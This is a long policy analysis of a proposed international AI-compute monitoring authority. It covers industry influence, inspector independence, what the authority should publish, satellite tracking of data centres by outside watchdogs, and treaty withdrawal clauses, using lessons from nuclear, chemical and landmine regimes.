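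The one-page document asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Each company would therefore choose its own auditor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports. A board could learn that its company's safeguards had failed without having to tell the government.

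President Trump defended self-policing partly on the grounds that the models were too complex for outsiders to "get into", which is a clear case of dependence on industry expertise. But the agreement does not meet Carpenter and Moss's full standard. The companies clearly helped write it, but Trump already opposed federal legislation, so it is hard to tell whether they influenced him. The companies also did not all want to avoid regulation. Görgen reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brought the Senate's majority leader ideas for a law on catastrophic risks the day before.

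Görgen also describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to launch their own standards body by early 2027. The body would define how companies report incidents. An international authority might adopt these definitions because they are ready-made, and could then miss whatever the companies had chosen to leave out. It should first test the definitions on known incidents.

### The list of approved techniques

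The choice of training techniques is probably the decision in the MIRI draft most open to industry influence. Inspectors check a company's code against an approved list, which covers how a model is structured, how it learns from errors, how its data is prepared and how work is divided among chips. The list does not cover techniques that leave the model's internal numbers unchanged, such as writing better prompts.

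Suppose a company asks the Technical Body to approve a method that cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by 10 per cent. The company truthfully describes it as a way to save electricity, but it also lets a developer train a slightly more capable model without exceeding the FLOP limit. If the Technical Body approved ten such methods and their effects multiplied, a model would need only 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the original compute. A training run at the limit could then produce a model as capable as one that previously needed almost three times as much compute. In effect, the limit would have almost tripled without any minister voting for it, and few people outside the industry would understand that this had happened.

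A company could also use the list against competitors. It might persuade reviewers that a rival's method was dangerous, or get its own patented method approved and charge everyone else for using it.

The American and Chinese vetoes offer some protection, since Chinese experts would look hard at a method that helped only American companies. The vetoes offer less protection against a method that helped companies in both countries. The charter could require the reviewers to publish an estimate of how much each method reduced the need for compute, and require a matching cut in the FLOP limit. In the example, the limit would fall from 10^24 to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Companies could save electricity but would gain no extra capability, so they would have much less reason to lobby.

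### Keeping inspectors independent, and the cost in recruits

**Cooling-off periods** would stop inspectors from going straight to a company they had judged. Someone with a $500,000-a-year job offer could lose $740,000 under a two-year ban, even if the authority kept paying her $130,000 salary. Paying 14 leavers a year would cost the authority about $3.6 million annually. Many engineers would refuse to join on those terms, especially since two years away from AI work would leave their skills out of date. A one-year paid ban, covering only companies whose cases the inspector had handled, would deter fewer people, but there are so few leading companies that it might still rule out most of the jobs she wanted.

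Newcomers need a different rule because AI companies often pay engineers partly in shares, and a recruit might own millions of dollars' worth of stock in a company under inspection. Disclosing the shares would not remove the conflict of interest, so the authority should make inspectors sell them or stay away from that company's cases. A forced sale can bring a large tax bill, which is why US law lets federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict defer the tax. An AI authority's members could agree to do the same for its inspectors.

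An in-house laboratory would probably help recruitment, because researchers like having chips. Moss and Carpenter report that American public health agencies with their own scientific expertise were more independent of industry than the agency that oversees gun dealers. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s would cost $17.5 million a year. To test a proposed method, the laboratory could use them at 50 per cent utilisation to train one model of 10^22 FLOP with the method and another without it in about 11 hours. Some methods help only in larger runs, and a comparison at the draft's upper limit would occupy the laboratory for nearly seven weeks. The laboratory would also have to guard its results closely, since it might discover the improvements that the treaty was trying to prevent.

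Competing review teams would make it harder for a company to win everyone over. Moss and Carpenter warn, however, that dividing a complex subject between regulators can leave each with too little expertise and make both more dependent on the industry. Two teams of 20 would need 40 specialists, and the authority might struggle to find that many. It could get much of the benefit from a single team with two or three "devil's advocates" to argue against each approval. The role should rotate, because colleagues soon learn to ignore someone who always objects.

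A public log of the authority's contacts with companies would deter few job applicants. It should record who spoke to whom, when and on what subject, whether in meetings, calls or messages. Engineers might be less frank if every call appeared in the log, so the authority could publish entries three months late and leave out technical secrets. University researchers and rival companies could then compare the log with later approvals. The log would not show companies' lobbying of Washington or Beijing unless those governments agreed to publish their own contacts about the authority's decisions.

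## What should it publish, and what can outsiders check?

How much outsiders can check depends on how much the authority has to publish. They cannot enter a data centre, but they can compare what inspectors publish with satellite images, building permits and company statements. A log of companies' contacts with the authority would be of little use to university researchers unless they could also read the authority's decisions.

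### Sorting public from secret

| Publish at once | Publish late or in summary | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits and other rules | Inspection reports, after a year and without trade secrets | Models, code and training methods |
| Votes, budgets and unpaid dues | Total declared computing power in each country | Whistleblowers' names and personal files |
| Number of inspections and refusals in each country | Results of tests on new models | Intelligence supplied by governments |
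| Error rates | Log of contacts with companies | Dates of future inspections |
| Reasons for decisions, without secrets | Staff disagreements about evidence | Layouts of military computing sites |

A ban on research is harder to publish than other rules. Researchers need to know what it forbids, but a detailed list of forbidden methods would help a secret project identify ideas worth trying. The authority could publish the broad categories and answer detailed questions privately. Nobody should be punished for breaking a rule that was neither published nor explained to them.

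The authority would have to test itself to learn its error rate. It could ask some operators to leave a few chips out of their declarations, then count how many of these omissions its inspectors noticed. If they found 45 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. Publishing one figure for all methods combined would be safer than publishing one for each, which would show cheats which method is weakest. False alarms are easier to count, and publishing them by country would help show whether they were unfair to some.

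The same report should include near misses. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) describes an audit of a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record, because no rule required one. Without such a rule for inspectors, there would also be no official record of an inspector who opened the wrong files and closed them again.

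### What nuclear and chemical inspectors publish

Every year the IAEA's staff send its Board a Safeguards Implementation Report, which describes the problems inspectors met during the previous year. The Board normally publishes a statement of the main conclusions, some background and a summary. Only member states receive the full report.

Somebody leaked the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safeguards report for 2012 to the media. *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Goldschmidt, 2013) shows how much information the public had not been getting. Seventy-one states had not answered the agency's questions in time. Several had delayed inspectors or restricted their sampling, but the report did not name them. It did name states that sent their accounts more than forty days late. Brazil had over 180 late reports, 18 per cent of its total, while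 Syria had only two, which were all the reports it owed. An AI monitoring authority that published such figures should therefore give both the number and the share of late reports.

Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's inspections department, worried more about limits on access than about late paperwork. He wanted the agency to name any state whose problems might point to secret nuclear work, possibly in the public part of the report. But staff might write less frankly if they knew that every criticism would become a diplomatic incident. An AI authority could give a state six months to correct a problem, then publish the state's name and explanation. It could publish refusals of access immediately, because they are simple facts.

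Some restricted IAEA reports have reached the public anyway. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is marked as restricted but available on an outside website. The Express Tribune (2026) quoted an IAEA report on Iran that Reuters had seen. Leaks inform people, but the leaker chooses which document to release and when, and can withhold another that contradicts it.

The OPCW publishes its governing bodies' decisions, annual counts of inspections, and versions of its investigators' reports on chemical attacks in Syria. It keeps companies' declarations and the reports of routine inspections confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets it release general information about its work if the members decide to, and information about a particular state if that state agrees. An AI authority should not need an accused state's agreement to publish information about that state.

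### The few duties in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires a public statement only from a state that takes a Protective Action. The Director-General may release the results of tests on new models to reduce the risk of extinction, but does not have to. Reports on the monitoring of researchers go to the Executive Council, so a scientist in Canada could not find out how many colleagues had been interviewed by American and Chinese officials. When the Council proposes an amendment, it must explain its reasons to the parties, but not to anyone else.

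Scher and colleagues acknowledge the tension between disclosure and confidentiality, and argue that a secrecy clause in the IAEA's statute has not stopped it from publishing regular, detailed reports on developments in its field. But readers cannot learn from a report on the state of nuclear technology whether the inspectors did their job. A better model is the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2021), a public report on its inspection system that the Director General sends to the General Conference.

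Test results need a more careful rule. Suppose the Technical Body finds that a new method lets a permitted model match one trained with ten times as much compute. The public should know that the training limit has become too loose, but describing the method would help people evade the limit. The Director-General could publish the size of the improvement and keep the method secret. If the Director-General decides to publish nothing, they should have to give written reasons, which outside experts could read later.

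### Watchdogs for mines, uranium and sarin

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has no inspectorate. Governments report on their own stockpiles and minefields, and campaigners check them through the Landmine Monitor, which they set up in 1998. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes a network of more than a dozen researchers who cover over 30 countries, mostly using public information. Alcalde's *What happens when a treaty has been signed?* gives an earlier figure of 60 to 100 people for each report, so the network may have shrunk, though the two counts may cover different jobs.

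The Monitor's latest edition counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because the Monitor does not report from war zones. Its findings can embarrass a government into admitting a violation. Yemen did so in 2013, after Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Monitor, reported that Yemeni troops had laid mines in 2011. But campaigners cannot demand military records. When Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines around the city of Izium, Ukraine said only that it would study the report.

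Outside groups have sometimes identified a nuclear site before inspectors reached it. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz to make reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small group in Washington, bought satellite images and concluded that the plant was probably for enriching uranium instead. IAEA inspectors confirmed this in February 2003, when they found centrifuges being installed in a pilot plant.

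The institute's readings of images have been less certain when they depended on guessing people's intentions. In August 2015 it suggested that vehicles at Parchin, an Iranian military site, might be part of a clean-up before inspectors arrived. Iran's foreign minister said they were there for roadworks. No one could tell from the images what the vehicles were for.

Open-source investigators studying the war in Syria made a similar mistake about distance. After the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, UN inspectors published the directions from which two rockets had come. Human Rights Watch drew the lines on a map, and they crossed at a Syrian army base more than nine kilometres away. In January 2014 Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, two American weapons specialists, calculated that the larger rocket could fly only about two kilometres. That ruled out the base as its launch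 site but did not clear the army, which also operated closer to the target. Outsiders could find the error because the UN had published its measurements.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public photographs and videos, had more success with the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun. Russia had shown drawings of Syrian chemical bombs to argue that Syria had not used them there. Bellingcat matched a metal cap photographed in the crater to one of those drawings, of a bomb called the M4000. The OPCW later concluded that Syria had dropped the same type of bomb on Ltamenah. Outside investigators had no access to the laboratory samples in either case, so they still depended on official inspectors to identify the sarin.

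### Finding data centres from orbit

Outsiders already track large data centres in much the same way. The research group Epoch AI announced an open database of them in November 2025, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The database covered 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

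A search for a data center often starts with a news report that names a county. Analysts look there for cleared land, then for large buildings with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. They then divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get a rough number of chips. Permits for diesel generators provide another check on the power estimate.

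At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The estimate was much worse at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

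Images can also expose false or premature claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared photographs of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre run by xAI, which had permits for 15. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines.

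An AI authority could make this work more useful by publishing each country's total declared computing power. If outsiders' errors at 50 similar sites were independent, their estimate of the total would fall within about 5 per cent of the truth four times in five. A larger gap between their estimate and the declared total would be worth investigating. Errors that affect many sites, such as a wrong assumption about cooling, would not cancel out. Totals should leave out sensitive military sites, because otherwise anyone could subtract the visible sites' computing power from the total and work out how much the military had.

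### What a photograph cannot show

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to an estimated 81,000 H100s. Analysts judged that one building was operating partly because its cooling fans looked blurred by movement in a satellite image. A site of that size could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours, but moving fans don't show whether the chips are training a model or only answering customers' questions.

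Even the number of chips is too uncertain to settle a charge of cheating. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have anywhere from about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. A small fraction of that range, 1,000 chips, is enough for a forbidden run lasting 24 days. Outsiders also often do not know which company is renting the chips.

Small sites are even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so 1,000 would need about 1.3 megawatts. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site that size can't be distinguished from outside by its power use, and large hospitals and cold stores also draw power around the clock. Larger sites could be hidden underwater, though this would be harder than other ways to cheat, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Satellites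 would probably help catch the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find.

Outsiders know least about the most important models. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A watchdog could therefore report that a company had doubled the size of its data centre, but not that it had trained a dangerous model there. Such a report is best used as a lead for further investigation. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest combining satellite images and public information with inspections of suspicious sites.

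### Who pays the watchdogs?

Watchdogs need scrutiny too, starting with their funding. Governments fund much of the Landmine Monitor. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, paid for research on casualties and mine clearance in 2025 but not for research on whether governments obeyed the ban. The Monitor discloses this restriction, so readers can take it into account. Bellingcat has accepted grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and Russia has used such links to dismiss its work. The funding is a reason to check Bellingcat's evidence, which anyone can do by comparing the bomb cap with the drawing.

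Epoch AI also sells custom research and advice, and its customers could include companies it tracks. In January 2025 it admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' report is not fully independent support for Epoch AI's methods, because its author had worked on the database, as the report discloses.

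Outside groups that depend on officials for interviews may soften their criticism to keep that access, while groups without access may mistake secrecy for a sign of wrongdoing. Checking also takes training and money, since a recent high-resolution satellite image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Most published work therefore comes from a few groups in rich countries, which may scrutinize China more closely than their own governments.

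The authority could require accredited groups to publish their large donors, methods and corrections. It should not judge their opinions, because it would soon accredit only groups friendly to it. Groups without accreditation would still be free to publish their findings.

### Seats, replies and access to files

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may invite campaigners to their meetings as observers, but the MIRI draft opens its review conferences only to the parties. The authority's founders could admit accredited watchdogs to those conferences and to any Council session that doesn't discuss secrets. Excluding a group should require a majority vote and published reasons, since otherwise one government could keep out its critics.

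Watchdogs should also have a right to an answer. If a group submitted images of a possible undeclared data centre, the Technical Body would have 60 days to reply. A detailed reply could reveal a military site or warn a violator that inspectors were coming. In such cases the authority could say only that it had examined the evidence, and independent experts would later check whether it had. To prevent a flood of weak claims, each submission would have to explain its sources and methods, and each group could make perhaps ten a year. Governments might use friendly groups to plant accusations, so the authority would treat submissions only as leads.

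Those experts would need to see secret files. Britain has allowed similar access before. In 2016 David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed the country's terrorism laws, examined secret material on the intelligence agencies' bulk surveillance powers with a small security-cleared team. They studied about 60 cases, and Anderson published his conclusion that the agencies had proved their need for three of the four powers. VERTIC, the London research centre, had a more limited role from 2007 as an observer of joint British and Norwegian work on verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

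The authority's member states could elect nine experts from candidates nominated by universities and watchdogs. Each year the experts would compare a random sample of the authority's files with what it had published. If 5 per cent of the files contradicted the public account, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent, so the experts should also be free to pick files that a watchdog's complaint gave them reason to suspect.

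The experts would read the files under the same precautions as the complaints reviewers, and would face criminal penalties for disclosing them. They could publish whether the authority's account was accurate, incomplete or misleading, along with any dissenting opinions. They could not show the public their evidence, so readers would have to trust their judgement. The Director-General could ask them to remove a secret from their report, but not to change the verdict.

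## Does the right to withdraw restrain the authority?

A government could withdraw as a last resort if the experts' report showed that the authority had misled it. Most arms control treaties include this right, which gives inspectors a reason to treat members decently. But a state caught cheating could use the same right to send the inspectors home, as North Korea did.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a failing organisation can either leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore. Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation then loses their criticism.

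Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) applied this idea to international agreements. Unlike cheating, withdrawal is lawful and public, and it usually requires notice, which gives the departing state time to bargain. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed to crash victims. Airlines flying to and from the country agreed to raise the cap from about $8,300 to $75,000 per passenger, and the United States cancelled its notice before it took effect.

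Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but reported in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that only 191 of 5,416 treaties, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way.

An exit clause also works like insurance, since states will accept a more demanding treaty if they can leave when it turns out badly. But after joining, members who expect others to leave put less effort into complying. Organisations that decide by majority vote are more likely to have exit clauses than those that require unanimity, presumably because states that can be outvoted want another form of protection. Most members under the MIRI draft would have no vote, so they would need that protection even more.

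### What the clauses require

| Agreement | Notice | Who receives it | What the state must do before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council, with reasons | Nothing more |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | All parties, the Executive Council and the UN Security Council, with reasons | Nothing more |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months, or until the war ends if the state is fighting one | All parties and the UN Security Council, with a full explanation | Nothing more |
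| MIRI draft | 12 months | The Technical Body, with no duty to give reasons | Give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The MIRI draft copies its grounds for withdrawal from the nuclear and chemical treaties. A state may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, suggests that a state may have to decide this in good faith, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no procedure for checking whether it did. All of a state's duties continue during the notice period, and leaving does not excuse earlier violations.

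### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Its declaration did not match the inspectors' findings, so the IAEA asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), the agency then demanded a "special inspection" under a power it had never used before, and North Korea refused again. In March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), North Korea said it was leaving because it found a military exercise threatening and because the inspectors lacked objectivity.

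The threat worked. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. North Korea stayed in the treaty, but it had gained this bargaining power by turning away inspectors who had good grounds for suspicion.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. PBS (2003) reported that North Korea also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

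Lawyers and governments disagreed about whether the withdrawal was valid. Kirgis thought the missing notice did not necessarily invalidate it, because the treaty words the notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition. According to VOA, Japan said in April that North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the procedure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the general view as being that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, when the three months were up.

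This dispute made little practical difference. The notice period exists partly to give the Security Council time to act, and most of its permanent members apparently found North Korea's reasons inadequate, according to the Acronym Institute. But two years later, the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* said the Council was still ignoring the matter. The Council imposed sanctions within a week after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

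Park argues in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty still did an important job because inspectors exposed North Korea's violations. That is fair, but it weakens the argument that a right to withdraw is a check on abuse. North Korea accused the inspectors of bias and used its right to withdraw to escape a correct finding.

An AI treaty could at least rule out the one-day notice by requiring a state that cancels its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. It could also stop a departing state from keeping what it gained as a member. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back equipment from a customer state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft's surrender rule goes further because it covers chips that the state bought or made itself.

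### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Mine Ban Treaty, the last of them in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They left because they feared Russia, which never joined, and not to escape an abusive inspectorate, since the treaty has no inspectors. Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, so it says it has "suspended" the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow suspension. Mine casualties rose in 2025, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar and Syria, so it would be wrong to blame these withdrawals.

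Five neighbouring countries gave up a ban within months of each other because of one country outside it. A halt to AI development would come under the same pressure if a large country stayed out and kept developing AI.

The United States has been leaving organisations on a much larger scale. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, cited by the United Nations University (2026), President Trump ordered withdrawals from dozens of international bodies and treaties. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect the same month, a year after the country gave notice. By then, WHO's members had approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than planned. A rich member can badly damage an organisation by leaving, but the damage alone doesn't make the organisation behave better.

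Weaker states can sometimes win concessions if they act together. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they would leave the West African bloc ECOWAS. Less than a month later, ECOWAS lifted many of its sanctions on Niger. It gave humanitarian reasons, but it was also trying to persuade the three countries to stay. They still left in January 2025.

Research on international organisations suggests that states often leave as a way of bargaining. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, examined 488 withdrawals since 1914 and found that states typically left to try to change the organisation, at some sacrifice to themselves, and that withdrawals were often temporary. Their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), studied economic organisations and found that leaving hurts a state's reputation, for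 example by lowering its chance of election to the Security Council, but on average causes the state limited material harm. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that an organisation can usually survive the loss of an average member and will more often adapt than die.

This evidence suggests that the right to withdraw can restrain ordinary organisations, but it may not carry over to an AI monitoring authority. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would lose its data centres, whereas states that leave a trade body keep their factories. Two of the authority's members would also be far from average.

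### What leaving would cost a small state

Suppose Uruguay has 2,000 H100 chips, worth about $60 million, which run software for its banks and hospitals. American inspectors pass a Uruguayan company's secrets to a competitor, the Council ignores Uruguay's complaint, and Uruguay gives notice that it will withdraw. Over the next twelve months, the draft requires Uruguay to hand over or permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 chips, without compensation. The Technical Body and American and Chinese officials supervise the process.

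Uruguay would not gain the freedom to build advanced AI by withdrawing. Article XII allows Protective Actions against non-members too, and members would restrict sales of new chips to Uruguay. Scher and colleagues write that states which leave "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". Uruguay would also lose its right to raise a dispute under Article XI, including one about the misuse of force.

A country that withdrew would gain some privacy. Foreign auditors would leave and its researchers would no longer have to attend interviews, although other countries' satellites would still be watching. A government that cared more about its citizens' privacy than about having its own AI industry might choose to leave, so the right to withdraw has some value.

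It is a very weak threat, though. An organisation fears losing a member that contributes something valuable, but Uruguay pays nothing into the regular budget, and its departure would slightly reduce the inspectors' work by leaving them 2,000 fewer chips to monitor.

A few medium-sized countries would have more influence. If the Netherlands left, it would have to give up the chipmaking equipment in its territory, but the Council would struggle to replace the Dutch engineers who build and service the machines. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with this kind of leverage might get seats on the Council.

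### What leaving would cost a great power

Nobody could force the United States to hand its data centres to officials approved by China. If the United States withdrew, the agreement would formally remain in force, but China would be unlikely to keep to the training limits while American companies ignored them. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was also supposed to last indefinitely. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

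Either power could therefore demand almost anything by threatening to leave, so the right to withdraw is a stronger check for these two countries than for any others. They also need it least, because each can already veto the Council's decisions and see all of the Technical Body's information.

Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving harder for the great powers too. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. New chips could need regular licences from several countries, or the most important data centres could be built in third countries able to seize them. Any of these would make the surrender rule more equal. But a government might misuse a switch in an unrelated dispute. Licences that ran out over several months would be safer, because they would give the two sides time to settle the dispute.

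### Could a halt survive free exit?

The case against an easier exit is strong. Helfer distinguishes agreements that benefit only their members from those that benefit everyone. A country that leaves a trade agreement loses the low tariffs it received, so a generous exit clause does little harm, but one that leaves a treaty on the ozone layer still benefits from other countries' efforts to protect it. Leaving an AI halt would be even more tempting, because the departing country could get ahead of those still observing it. Fear that another member might leave could restart the AI race early, just as a fixed end date could.

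If one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, no country can have a right to leave and build it. On that view, some version of the surrender rule is essential, because any other kind of exit would endanger the states that stay. But if advanced AI is dangerous only in more ordinary ways, it is very hard to defend taking a country's computers because it objects to an inspectorate.

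Even on MIRI's assumptions, the draft's version has a gap, because it gives a departing state twelve months to surrender its chips without specifying when they must stop running. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, some 1,600 times the training limit. Inspectors would be watching at first, but the state could expel them, as North Korea did before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

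The founders could require a departing state to switch off and seal its large clusters within days of giving notice, starting with the biggest, but to destroy or export them only in the final month of the notice period. If the authority offered before then to dismiss the inspectors who had leaked secrets, Uruguay could cancel its notice and unseal its clusters. If the chips had been destroyed early, it would have no large clusters to restart. Clusters that run hospitals could stay on under constant supervision until the hospitals found a replacement.

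Forbidding withdrawal would probably be less effective than it sounds. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left WHO around 1949 and 1950, though neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. They came back within a few years, and the organisations recorded their departures as temporary absences. A ban would also deter countries that were unsure about joining, and a worldwide halt would need those countries to take part.

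### Narrower ways out

A state could instead suspend only the duty that the authority had abused. The founders would have to write this option into the charter because, as Helfer explains, a state can normally leave or suspend a treaty only as a whole. For example, Uruguay might refuse American inspectors for 90 days and admit international staff in their place. The chip register and meters would keep working, so detection would suffer very little. The complaints reviewers could decide within two weeks whether the suspension was justified. These limits matter, as Iran showed when its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing of June 2025 and inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium.

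Judges could also set the terms on which a state leaves. Every state would keep the right to leave, because the great powers would never let a court decide whether their supreme interests were at stake. But if independent judges found that the authority had seriously abused its powers, the departing state would receive the market value of its chips, guaranteed access to ordinary AI services abroad, and a continuing right to complain about Protective Actions. Otherwise it would receive none of these. Under this arrangement, judges would have examined the inspectors' evidence before accepting North Korea's 1993 charge of bias.

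Compensation would also make a small state's threat more credible. Paying Uruguay $60 million would take well over half of a budget the size of the OPCW's, so the Director-General would have a good reason to deal with the leaking inspectors first. The judges would need the same protection as the complaints reviewers, because their decision could cost the authority a great deal of money.

Finally, the members could end the authority together. This normally takes every party's consent unless the treaty provides otherwise. Some treaties let a governing body end them, and others lapse if too few members remain. Letting a simple majority end an AI halt would be reckless, because with 150 parties, 76 governments could do it, and many of them might have no large data centres and hope to grow rich from other countries' AI.

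A safer rule would let two-thirds of the parties dissolve the authority's Council and senior staff without changing the limits on training. The meters, seals and chip counts would stay in place under a caretaker while members negotiated a replacement. This continuity is essential because replacing inspectors can take years. In Iraq, almost four years passed between the last UNSCOM inspections and the arrival of its successor's inspectors. The United States and China would resist a rule that could remove them from the Council, and no vote could stop them from making a separate agreement. But under this rule a small state could threaten the authority without first offering to give up its own computers. It would need 99 other parties to agree, so a quarrel over one company's secrets would not be enough, though a proven pattern of spying might be.
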